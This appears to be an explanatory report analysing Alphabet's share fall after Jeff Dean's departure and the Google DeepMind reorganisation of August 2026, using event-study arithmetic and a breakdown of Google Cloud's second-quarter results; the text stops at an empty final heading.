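# Market and investor reaction to Jeff Dean's departure and the Google DeepMind reorganisation of August 2026

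## What Google announced on August 5, 2026

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years to found a startup, and that Demis Hassabis was giving up the post of chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the company's AI models. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed more than 4% lower that day. Two weeks earlier, Alphabet had reported that revenue at its cloud-computing division was up 82% from a year earlier. Dean and Hassabis were the two people most closely associated with Google's AI research, and investors disagreed about how much the leadership changes mattered. Some began to ask whether a company with such fast-growing sales of computing power needs to build the most capable models itself.

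### Alphabet, its cloud business and its models

Investors buy shares in Alphabet, and Google is by far its largest business. Most of Alphabet's revenue still comes from advertising. In the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026, Alphabet (2026) reported revenue of $119.8 billion, including $81.6 billion from advertising and $24.8 billion from Google Cloud.

Google Cloud sells computing power, software and access to AI models to other organisations, which mostly pay by subscription or for what they use. Its revenue also includes office software, such as the business versions of Gmail and Docs, and complete systems built around the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs. Google trains and runs its own models on TPUs, rents them to cloud customers and sells them, but it does not have enough for all three. The Reuters report *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its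 big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), which drew on people inside the company, described tension between the cloud division and DeepMind over who got the chips.

DeepMind uses its share to build Gemini, the family of models behind the AI answers in Google Search and Google's chatbot app. Businesses buy access to the same models through Google Cloud. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, said that 950 million people use the app each month and called Gemini a key driver of growth in the cloud business (Pichai, 2026).

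A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Gemini 3 was one in November 2025, but by August 2026 Google's main rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved ahead, and the next flagship Gemini was late.

Alphabet explains in its annual report for 2025 that it has centralised part of its AI research, including the development of frontier models, and reports this work at the parent-company level. Google Cloud's results therefore include what customers pay to use Gemini but not the cost of the central research that produced it. This accounting is relevant to the later argument over whether Google should keep building frontier models.

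### The new posts

Pichai and Hassabis announced the changes in separate messages to staff, which Google published the same day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The Alphabet title was new; Dean had been chief scientist of Google.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini, frontier research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Hassabis would continue to advise him. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind.

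Nobody took over the title of chief executive at DeepMind. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026) that this meant Google was partly absorbing the laboratory (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Fortune). A spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis was moving to an "expanded role". The role may well cover more subjects, but it carries less authority, because Hassabis will have few direct reports, as an Alphabet spokesperson told Cai (*Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Reuters, August 5). At a meeting of the whole laboratory on August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams were moving out of DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. The move supports the engineers' reading as far as administration goes,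 but it is weaker evidence about research, which those teams did not do.

### Dean, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu

Google had two AI laboratories for most of the time it was becoming an AI company, and Dean and Hassabis each represented one.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Reuters, though other reports put the price nearer $500 million. He kept running it from London, with some independence from Google. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

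Dean joined Google in 1999, when it had about 20 employees. He and Sanjay Ghemawat built much of the infrastructure the company still runs on, and in 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, an American research unit separate from Hassabis's. He also started the TPU chip programme, according to *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to investors (GCP is Google's cloud platform). Investors could therefore associate Dean, unlike Hassabis, with Google's chips and data centres as well as its models.

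In April 2023, Pichai merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in response to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had caught Google off guard a few months before. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would be chief executive of the new unit. Dean would be Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and would lead the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Those models became Gemini, and Dean led their development jointly with Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and, later, Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI in June 2026. None of the three remained at Google after August 5. Kan and colleagues count Kavukcuoglu as a fourth co-lead and the only one still at Google.

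Investors knew Kavukcuoglu much less well. He trained as an aerospace engineer, took a doctorate in computer science under the AI researcher Yann LeCun at New York University and joined DeepMind in 2012. There he started the deep-learning team and led work on DQN, a program that learned to play video games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. At the 2023 merger, Hassabis put him in charge of a new scientific board to oversee the direction of research (*Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis, 2023). In 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, to get Gemini into the company's products faster. *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the job came with a move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

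By August 2026, job titles no longer matched the division of work. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing Gemini's development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed management of the model to deputies soon after starting it in 2023. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports a similar account from two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who added that nobody had pushed him out. Albergotti also reports that Dean had few direct reports and ran no major division.

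All of these sources are anonymous, and some may have had an interest in making the change look orderly, but Pichai's 2025 appointment of Kavukcuoglu is on the record and supports their account. If the sources are right, the announcement changed the daily management of Gemini less than the titles suggest. The number of Dean's direct reports is still a poor guide to what Google lost, because a technical leader can matter a great deal without managing many people.

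### Discovery Loop

Three colleagues left with Dean. Ghemawat's designs include the Google File System and Bigtable, which store data across very large numbers of machines. Quoc Le co-founded Google Brain. Vinyals was a vice president of research at DeepMind, and in 2014 he, Le and Ilya Sutskever wrote a paper on sequence-to-sequence learning that much of today's language modelling builds on. The four colleagues' company, Discovery Loop, is based in Palo Alto, and Dean is its chief executive.

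Discovery Loop plans to automate research with an AI system that proposes an experiment, runs it, evaluates the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next one. The system would repeat this thousands of times, with many experiments running at once. Jacobs and Dean say in *Radical Reads Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* that the company will start with machine learning, then move to other sciences and engineering. It is starting there because machine learning experiments run entirely on computers and the company can use its discoveries to improve its own system, which makes it, in Dean's description, its own first customer. Radical Ventures' *Our investment in Discovery Loop* lists medicine, materials science and clean energy among the later fields.

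Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for profit-seeking companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Dean connected the choice of this form with leaving Google. He told The New York Times, in an interview quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that the founders might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. A listed company can do that too, within limits, but it has to answer to shareholders who mostly bought the stock for its earnings. Dean did not name any project that Google had stopped him from pursuing.

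The venture-capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the first funding round, joined by Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet itself. The round was still open in August. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on December 2 that it had closed at $1.2 billion, with more than 200 individual investors taking part, but did not give Alphabet's share. The company then had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 of its automated loops. Dean also said its productivity per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not specify, so the figure is hard to use. The round is clearer evidence that investors were willing to put a very large sum behind four engineers whom Google had employed until August.

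Google no longer employs the four founders, but Pichai described it as a founding investor in their company and its cloud partner. He said that the two sides would collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems. Google will supply computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*. The cloud contract is ordinary business for Google Cloud, which already serves other AI laboratories. The contract and the shareholding do little to compensate DeepMind for losing Dean's and Vinyals's work on Gemini.

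### The reasons Google gave

Hassabis wrote that he was changing roles because artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "close at hand" and he wanted time for the larger questions it raises. People in the industry use the term to mean, roughly, AI that is as capable as a human across the board. He would also spend more time on Isomorphic. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing this kind of role. He said only that Dean wanted to try something new after 27 years.

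Google's stated reason for the changes at the laboratory was speed. Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate its work and stay focused on the frontier, and acknowledged that it needed to improve in some areas. Kavukcuoglu, in a third memo, made the plan for Gemini his main concern and asked for "absolute intention and velocity". Neither blamed the late model for the change of leadership. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also notes that Google did not attribute the reshuffle to delays, and quotes a source who said Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases.

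Cai interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development and concluded that the reorganisation was part of an effort to retake the lead in models. This need not contradict the memos, since Hassabis may have wanted to give up management and Pichai may have wanted someone in charge who would focus entirely on Gemini.

Reuters noted that day that Alphabet had not explained what prompted the two moves or why they coincided. A Google spokesperson told Axios that they were not connected. That fits what is known of their history reasonably well. Hassabis's withdrawal had been under way for at least a year, whereas Dean told Wired that the idea for Discovery Loop had come together only in recent weeks. Still, Pichai announced both in one memo on a trading day. Shareholders had to respond to the two changes at once, so the fall in the share price is not enough by itself to show which they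 minded more.

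## How far Alphabet's shares fell, and what a one-day fall can show

Alphabet's voting shares fell 4.1%, from about $377 at the close on August 4 to about $362 at the close on August 5. That took more than $180 billion off the company's market value (the share price times the number of shares). The price dropped suddenly around midday, just as the news came out, so the announcements almost certainly set off the fall. It is much harder to say whether $180 billion is a sensible estimate of what Google lost.

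### August 5

The Wall Street Journal reported Dean's departure, and Google published the messages from Pichai and Hassabis at around the same time. At 12:14 p.m. in New York, an alert from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *谷歌短线跳水 日内跌超5%* (2026), reported a sudden fall of more than 5% in Alphabet's shares, to $357.72, and cited Dean's departure as the reason. Three minutes later, Investing.com's *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026) reported a session low 5.4% below the previous close and also covered Hassabis's move.

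The shares then recovered about a quarter of the loss. By 1:21 p.m. they were at $362.43, down 4%, according to *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Down 4%* (Byerly, 2026). *Alphabet Stock Tumbles Following Major AI Reshuffle and Executive Departure* (Raghunath, 2026) gives a price of $362 for the day as a whole. About 46 million voting shares had traded by early afternoon, 42% more than on an average full day.

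Headlines put the fall at 3%, 4% or 5%, mostly because the outlets checked the price at different times. The shares were down 5% at a quarter past twelve and 4% an hour later, and a price taken while they were still falling would have shown a smaller drop. Alphabet's two listed share classes add a little to the confusion because they trade a few dollars apart. GOOGL shares carry a vote and GOOG shares do not. Benzinga's *Alphabet Stock Dives as Key AI Leadership Exits* (2026) quotes GOOG at $360.32, down 4.01%, which implies a close of about $375 the day before. The percentage falls for the two classes are nearly the same, but anyone following the price over several weeks needs to compare prices for the same class.

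*诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* (刘 and 吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the loss of market value at more than $180 billion. The data site Equibles lists 12.23 billion Alphabet shares, so a fall of about $15.30 per share comes to $187 billion, which is consistent with Yicai's figure.

The shares did not recover in August. GOOG closed at $355.84 on August 10 and fell another 3.6% the next morning, to about $343 (Jones, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Trading Down 3.6%*). GOOGL was at $344.72 on August 19 and about $341 a day later (Walen, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Down 1.2%*). It was back at $346.96 on August 25 before it slipped to $342 (Lincoln, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Down 1.4%*). On August 31, GOOG traded at $335.41, down from $342.88 at the previous close (Edgeman, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Trading Down 2.2%*). That was almost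 11% below its price just before the announcement.

Share prices also respond to news about interest rates, competitors and spending, and the longer the period, the harder it is to attribute a change to one event. The further decline over four weeks therefore does not prove that investors came to think worse of the departures. The lack of a rebound is evidence against the simple explanation that traders panicked on August 5 because well-known people were leaving, then changed their minds within days.

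### Taking out the market's part

Shares tend to rise and fall together, so some of any day's move has nothing to do with the company. Economists use a method called an event study to remove that part. They first take a period before the event, often several months of daily prices, and measure how the share usually moves with a market index such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies. From this they work out what the share would have done on the day of the event if only the market had affected it. The difference between the actual and the expected move is the abnormal return:

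abnormal return = share return − (α + β × market return)

A share's beta (β) measures its sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 1 moves, on average, by as much as the index. Google's finance page listed Alphabet's β as 1.23 in July 2026, so a 1% fall in the index would normally go with a fall of about 1.2% in Alphabet. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the index does not move. The calculations below leave it out because it is small. Even a share that doubled in a year while the market stood still would have an α of less than 0.3% a day.

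The formula can be applied to August 11, when Alphabet fell 3.6% in the morning and the S&P 500 closed 0.36% lower, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.36%* (2026). The expected move is 1.23 × −0.36%, or −0.44%, which leaves an abnormal return of about −3.2%. This result is rough because it compares a morning price with a closing index. Still, less than a week after the reorganisation, Alphabet had a second fall of several percent that the wider market's move does not explain. The fall may have been a delayed response to the same worries or a response to something else. An event study measures only the size of an unusual move, so researchers need other evidence to find the cause.

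Alphabet's shares fell 4.1% on August 5. The S&P 500 moves by less than 1% on most days, and within that range the abnormal return varies with the index's move as follows.

| S&P 500 return | Expected Alphabet return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | −1.2% | −2.9% |
| 0% | 0% | −4.1% |
| +1% | +1.2% | −5.3% |

The index would have had to lose 3.3% in a day to account for the whole fall. That would have been the day's main financial news, and neither Cai nor Benzinga mentions such a drop. Most of the fall was therefore specific to Alphabet. The method may slightly understate that part, because Alphabet is one of the largest companies in the S&P 500 and pulls the index down when it falls.

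### How unusual a 4% fall is

An abnormal return has to be judged against how much the share moves on an ordinary day. MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* lists the daily moves for the 64 trading days from late January to late April 2024. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far daily moves typically fall from their average, is 1.8%. That sample is old, but more recent prices look similar. The average daily move, ignoring direction, was 1.6% both in the seven days of October 2025 listed in TipRanks' *Alphabet Class A (GOOGL) Historical Prices* and over ten days in April 2026, the latter calculated from closing prices on the data site Stock Alarm.

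The fall on August 5 was thus about 2.3 standard deviations. If share returns followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), a fall that large would happen about once every 90 trading days, but extreme days are more common in real share returns. In the 2024 sample, Alphabet fell by more than 4% twice and rose by more than 4% once.

All three moves followed news about the company, and in two cases the news was about Gemini. The shares lost 7.5% on January 31, 2024, the day after quarterly results. They lost 4.4% on February 26, during a public row over historically inaccurate pictures generated by Gemini, and gained 4.6% on March 18, when Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks to put Gemini on the iPhone. Investors had therefore reacted about as strongly to news about Gemini before, in percentage terms. Alphabet was then worth less than half as much, so the same percentage change meant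 far fewer dollars.

Judged by daily figures alone, the fall could be a coincidence, because a share that falls by 4% a few times a year could happen to do so on the day of an announcement. Coincidence is much less likely given the timing within the day, since the price fell sharply and reached its low within minutes of the first reports.

The same day, the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal allowed advertisers to go ahead with a class action that accuses Google of overcharging them, and Benzinga gave this as an added reason for the fall. The claim is for about $5.7 billion, or 0.12% of Alphabet's market value. Even if investors had suddenly become certain that Google would pay the whole amount, that would explain about 0.12 percentage points of the fall.

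The shares were also already below their May peak of $408, and had fallen on July 23 over the company's spending plans, as Venema (2026) reported in *Dow Dives 506 Points as Alphabet Stock Sinks*. But their August 5 close of $362 was still 26% above the price at the end of March.

### The larger fall on June 22

Six weeks earlier, Alphabet's shares had fallen by more after two other departures. Shazeer announced in mid-June that he was going to OpenAI, and on Friday, June 19, Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate Jumper said he was joining Anthropic. American exchanges were closed that Friday for Juneteenth, so investors, who had already been able to trade on Shazeer's news, could not trade on Jumper's until Monday, June 22.

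Published reports disagree on how far Alphabet's shares fell that Monday. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* says they closed about 5% lower, their steepest one-day fall since May 2025, and that the company lost $264 billion in market value. InvestingCube's *Alphabet Stock Is Flashing Red. But Is the “Brain Drain” Sentiment Justified?* (2026) reports a fall of about 7% and a loss of $225 billion. A more exact figure of 7.2% also circulated.

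Both percentages can be right. The data site StatMuse lists $341.72 as the lowest price in June and $349.68 as its last recorded close for the month. If both prices are from June 22 and the previous close was about $368, the shares were down 7.2% at their lowest point that day and 5% at the close.

The dollar figures are harder to reconcile. A 5% fall from $368 is $18.40 a share, or $225 billion across 12.23 billion shares. InvestingCube's total therefore matches the 5% fall at the close, not the 7% printed beside it. A $264 billion loss would require a fall of nearly 6%, so that figure probably dates from earlier in the session, and $225 billion is the better estimate for the close.

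Other large technology shares reportedly also fell by 3% to 5% on June 22. Similar companies are a better benchmark for the day than the S&P 500, which also contains banks, retailers and oil companies and so understates a sell-off confined to technology. Each percentage point of Alphabet's value was then worth about $45 billion. A 3% fall among its peers would leave two points of Alphabet's fall, or about $90 billion, unexplained by the wider sell-off. A 4% fall would leave one point, and a 5% fall would leave none. IBTimes UK reports that Alphabet trailed other major technology stocks, so some of the fall was its own, but probably well under half.

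Alphabet's shares fell more on June 22 than on August 5, in both percentage and dollars, but the departures of Dean and his colleagues, together with Hassabis's move, probably cost Alphabet more relative to the rest of the market. Even if the S&P 500 had lost 1% on August 5, the abnormal part of Alphabet's fall that day would still have been about $130 billion.

The subtraction can also remove too much. The day before the June sell-off, The Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that AI models were becoming a commodity that customers could easily swap. If investors took that as bad news for every company that spends heavily on models, Alphabet and its peers would have fallen together, and the subtraction would hide that effect. Investors were also worried about the cost of AI, and Alphabet had raised about $141 billion in debt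 and equity since October. InvestingCube lists a California court decision on the design of online platforms as another possible cause. With so many possible causes, the June 22 fall is weak evidence of how much investors value individual researchers.

### Departures at other companies

Economists usually apply the method to dozens or hundreds of events at once, so that chance price movements on any one day average out. *Stock Prices and Top Management Changes* (Warner, Watts and Wruck, 1988) studied 269 American companies and found no average share-price reaction to announcements of a change in top management. Investors may still have reacted to individual changes, because a new chief executive can be good news at one company and bad news at another, and the two cancel out in the average.

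How a manager leaves seems to matter. Hayes and Schaefer (1999), in *How Much Are Differences in Managerial Ability Worth?*, compared managers whom other companies hired away as chief executives with managers who died suddenly. On average, a company's share price fell when its manager was hired away and rose when its manager died. The likely explanation is that other companies choose able managers, while sudden deaths are unrelated to ability. Dean is closer to the first group, since investors outside Google were ready to back him in a company of his own.

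Sudden deaths are useful to researchers because they don't suggest that the person had lost faith in the company. Nguyen and Nielsen's *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010) found that share prices fell by 0.85% on average after the sudden death of a director with no other ties to the company. Directors do a different job from engineers, and most companies in such samples are far smaller than Alphabet. But a 4% fall is well above that average, which suggests that investors were responding to more than the loss of the people.

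There is good evidence on how losing a leading scientist affects other researchers' output, though not on how it affects share prices. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. So losing a leading researcher can also lower the output of the people who remain, and Dean and Vinyals had worked with many people at DeepMind. A decline of that size would do real harm to the laboratory, but that harm alone would be worth far less than $180 billion.

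### Why $180 billion is not the price of four people

If the loss were divided equally among Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le, it would come to about $47 billion each, more than anyone pays for an engineer. The closest thing to a market price is the sum Google spent in 2024 to hire Shazeer and a team of his researchers away from their startup, which Cai puts at billions of dollars. For another comparison, Discovery Loop's investors paid $1.2 billion for part of the company. Even if that part were only a tenth, the whole company would be worth $12 billion.

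Much of the rest must come from what investors inferred. People who lead the development of a model know more about its prospects than shareholders do, so when several of them leave, shareholders may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the prospects are worse than they had thought. Dean had been planning Discovery Loop for only five weeks, according to Investing.com, and may have left because he liked his own idea better than anything at Google. Investors could not have known this at 12:14 p.m., but they did know that the next flagship Gemini was late and that two other prominent researchers had gone to rivals that summer.

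A share price responds only to news that investors did not already expect. They had known for weeks that the model was late, so the price on August 4 should already have reflected the delay. The June departures may have led some investors to expect further departures, in which case the fall on August 5 understates how much all the departures together reduced Alphabet's value. Shareholders had seen little of Hassabis's gradual withdrawal from daily management, so it was largely new to them.

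Different combinations of reactions to the two announcements could have produced the same total. Investors may have taken off four points for Dean and his colleagues and nothing for Hassabis, or two points for each. They may also have taken off five points for the departures and added one back because they liked the choice of Kavukcuoglu. If Google had announced the changes a day apart, each would have had its own abnormal return.

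Suppose Alphabet would be worth V more if it had a leading model over the coming years than if it did not. If investors infer from the news that Gemini is less likely to be such a model, Alphabet's value should fall by the drop in probability multiplied by V. The table shows how large that drop would have to be to account for the whole $187 billion, for three invented values of V.

| V | V as a share of Alphabet's value on August 4 | Drop in probability needed |
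|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 11% | 37 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 22% | 19 percentage points |
| $2 trillion | 43% | 9 percentage points |

In the middle row, an investor who had given Google a 50% chance of having a leading model would have had to cut that to 31% in one afternoon. That is a big revision for a few departures, though not an absurd one if the people leaving had run the project. In the bottom row the revision is modest, but the investor has to believe that more than two-fifths of Alphabet's value depends on leading in models. That is a strong assumption about a company that makes most of its money from advertising, unless the investor thinks Search will lose its users without a leading model.

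The sum also sets a minimum for V, because a probability cannot fall below zero. If investors had put Google's chances at 50% before the news, V would have to be at least $374 billion for this explanation to cover the whole loss, even if they put those chances at zero afterwards. If a leading model is worth less than that to Alphabet, either part of the fall had another cause or the market overreacted.

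## The second-quarter results: what the 82% growth in cloud revenue consisted of

The value of a leading model to Alphabet depends partly on how much of the company's growth comes from selling its own models. When Dean left, the latest evidence was the second-quarter results, published on July 22, 2026. Google Cloud's revenue had grown by 82% and Alphabet's net income had roughly quadrupled. Yet the shares fell by more than 3% that evening, apparently because Alphabet had spent more cash than it took in and planned to spend still more.

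### Growth over a year, not a quarter

Google Cloud's revenue was $24.77 billion between April and June 2026, up 82% from $13.62 billion in the same months of 2025. It rose 24% from $20.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so some reports are wrong to give the 82% as growth over the previous quarter. Year-on-year growth had already risen from 34% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, to 63% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The second-quarter result was well above analysts' forecast, which Tunguz puts at $22.3 billion.

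Cloud is only a fifth of Alphabet's revenue, but it contributed $11.1 billion of the $23.4 billion growth in that revenue. Cloud's operating income (profit before interest, tax and investment gains) rose from $2.8 billion to $8.8 billion. The $8.8 billion was 26.3% more than analysts had forecast, according to S&P Global (2026). Cloud's operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) rose from 20.7% to 35.6%.

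Cloud's 35.6% operating margin is a poor guide to whether Gemini pays for itself, because it excludes most of the cost of developing the models, which Alphabet records at the parent-company level. Activities at that level lost $5.8 billion in the quarter, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier, mainly because of AI research. If Alphabet had charged the whole loss to Cloud, Cloud's operating income would have been $3.0 billion and its margin 12%. That would charge Cloud too much, since Search and the Gemini app use the same models and the loss includes some legal and corporate costs.

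### Computing power, models and software

Alphabet does not publish separate revenue figures for rented computing power, access to models, business software or TPU systems, so the breakdown relies on the company's general descriptions and outside estimates.

In its results release, Alphabet (2026) credited the growth chiefly to Google Cloud Platform (GCP), the part of Cloud that rents out computing power and sells access to models, along with data and security tools. On its earnings call, Alphabet (2026) added that GCP had grown faster than Cloud as a whole. Workspace, the office software package, must therefore have grown by less than 82%. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, attributes the growth largely to "infrastructure and platform services". Infrastructure is mostly rented computing power, but platform services include access to models,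 so this wording does not separate growth in computing rental from growth in model access.

Kan and colleagues estimate that Gemini was earning $12 billion a year in the second quarter, or about $3 billion a quarter. If all of that were Cloud revenue, it would be 12% of the division's total. It would account for only 27% of the increase in Cloud revenue, even if Gemini had earned nothing a year earlier. Given this estimate, both percentages are upper limits, because some of the $3 billion may come from consumer subscriptions, which Alphabet reports outside Cloud.

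The estimate could also miss revenue that depends on Gemini indirectly. Pichai told analysts that customers often buy a complete product, such as a security or data-analysis system, in which the model is one part. A customer might choose Google's security software because Gemini improves it, but never pay for Gemini separately. But some of Cloud's revenue from models comes from selling competitors' models on its platform, and Kan and colleagues think that Anthropic's Claude has been responsible for much of the platform's strength.

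Outside developers and businesses were using Google's Gemini models to process about 22 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to Pichai. The increase was 6 billion in both the first and second quarters, although Kan and colleagues stress that percentage growth slowed from 60% to 38%. Gemini use grew steadily while Cloud's revenue growth accelerated, which suggests that something else caused most of the acceleration. The shortage of chips complicates this inference, since Pichai said that Google could not meet all the demand for its models.

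Part of the growth came from Alphabet's $29.5 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, completed in March 2026. Cloud's second-quarter revenue includes Wiz's sales, while the 2025 figure does not. Alphabet does not report those sales separately, but every $136 million of them would add one percentage point to Cloud's growth, so Wiz would need very large sales to account for much of the 82%.

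### Taking out the TPU sales

In the second quarter, Google delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres for the first time. A system includes the chips, software and installation. Google records most of the sales revenue when the customer takes control of the equipment, whereas it would record rent for the same chips gradually over the contract. Large deliveries can therefore raise growth sharply one year and reduce it the next, unless new orders keep coming.

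Kan and colleagues estimate these sales at about $1.2 billion. Without them, Cloud's revenue would be $23.57 billion, up 73% from $13.62 billion a year earlier, in line with their "low 70s". The table shows how the growth rate changes if the estimate is wrong.

| TPU system sales in the quarter | Growth in the rest of Cloud |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| $0.6 billion | 77% |
| $1.2 billion | 73% |
| $2.5 billion | 63% |

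The bottom row is close to the highest figure that fits what Alphabet has disclosed. Anat Ashkenazi, its finance chief, said on the call that Cloud's growth had accelerated meaningfully even without the system sales. Growth was 63% in the first quarter, so those sales cannot have been much above $2.5 billion and were probably well below it. On the $1.2 billion estimate, they account for about nine of the 82 percentage points of growth, and the rest of Cloud accounts for about 73.

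Ashkenazi expects Alphabet to record only a small part of the revenue from its existing agreements to sell systems in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

### How much depends on Anthropic

Google's rival Anthropic is also one of its largest known chip customers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed that Anthropic both rents TPUs from Google Cloud and buys TPU systems, in remarks that appear in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Kan and colleagues estimate that direct sales to Anthropic will account for more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027. This estimate excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents.

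These are shares of chips, and Alphabet does not publish any single customer's share of Cloud's revenue. It also does not say how much of Cloud's backlog, the contracted revenue that it has not yet earned, comes from Anthropic. The backlog was $514 billion at the end of June. Kan and colleagues estimate that TPU systems made up more than $150 billion of it, or at least 29%. That would leave at most 71% for GCP agreements, which Ashkenazi told analysts were the "vast majority" of the backlog, so the estimate may be too high. The TPU share is also an unreliable measure of Anthropic's share, because other companies buy TPU systems and Anthropic's rental contracts fall under GCP.

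The backlog's growth suggests that it depends heavily on a few customers. It was $106 billion a year earlier, according to Tunguz, and nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to more than $460 billion. Few companies could sign contracts large enough to add over $200 billion in three months. Alphabet also began counting contracts of a year or less in that quarter, so the comparison with 2025 slightly exaggerates the growth.

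Alphabet expects to turn just over half of the backlog into revenue within two years. That would average about $32 billion a quarter before any new contracts, roughly 30% more than Cloud's second-quarter revenue. The forecast assumes that customers can pay. Alphabet warns in its filing that if a party to one of its large, long-term agreements fails to meet its obligations, the company could lose payments and be left with capacity that it cannot easily use elsewhere. Dependence on Anthropic would concentrate that risk.

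### A profit of $112 billion

Alphabet's net income was $112.2 billion, up from $28.2 billion a year earlier. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud revenue growth in Q2 up 82%* misprints it as $112 million. The same article gives earnings of $9.11 a share, which comes to $112 billion for about 12.3 billion shares.

Most of the profit came from investments. Operating income grew by 30%, to $40.8 billion, and Alphabet recorded another $98.0 billion of other income, nearly all from increases in the value of its shares in other companies. These gains were almost entirely unrealised, meaning that Alphabet had not sold the shares. *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026) emphasises the rocket company SpaceX, while Constellation Research names both SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet names SpaceX and "a private company".

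The SpaceX stake was worth $94.1 billion at the end of June. Its value is easy to check because the shares now trade on an exchange, though Alphabet cannot yet sell them freely. The Anthropic stake is harder to value because Anthropic has no public share price. Alphabet generally leaves the value of such a stake unchanged until someone buys the same or similar shares, for example in a funding round, and then revalues the whole stake at that price. A funding round at Anthropic can therefore add tens of billions of dollars to Alphabet's profit even if Alphabet sells no shares.

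Alphabet valued its holdings of this kind at $124.3 billion and said they consisted primarily of one private company. If that company is Anthropic, as Constellation Research's account implies, the stake was worth at least $62 billion on Alphabet's books. Unrealised gains for the quarter were $77.4 billion on private holdings and $21.4 billion on listed and other shares. This split does not show how much came from Anthropic and how much from SpaceX, because SpaceX was still private at the start of the year and part of its gain probably came before it listed.

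Alphabet has also promised up to $20 billion more to a private company it does not name, if that company meets certain targets by 2030. If this is Anthropic too, it may spend some of the money on Google's computing power, and Cloud would then record Alphabet's own cash as revenue. Because Alphabet is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, a bad year for Anthropic could reduce both Alphabet's chip sales and the value of its stake.

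Cloud did much better than analysts expected, but without the gains, Alphabet's profit per share was roughly what they had forecast. If Alphabet owes tax on the gains at the US federal rate of 21%, removing them leaves net income of about $34 billion, or $2.76 a share. Analysts had expected $2.91, according to Constellation Research. Most of the difference comes from a $2.1 billion charge for damages that a Swedish court awarded to the price-comparison company PriceRunner.

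### Why cash flow was negative

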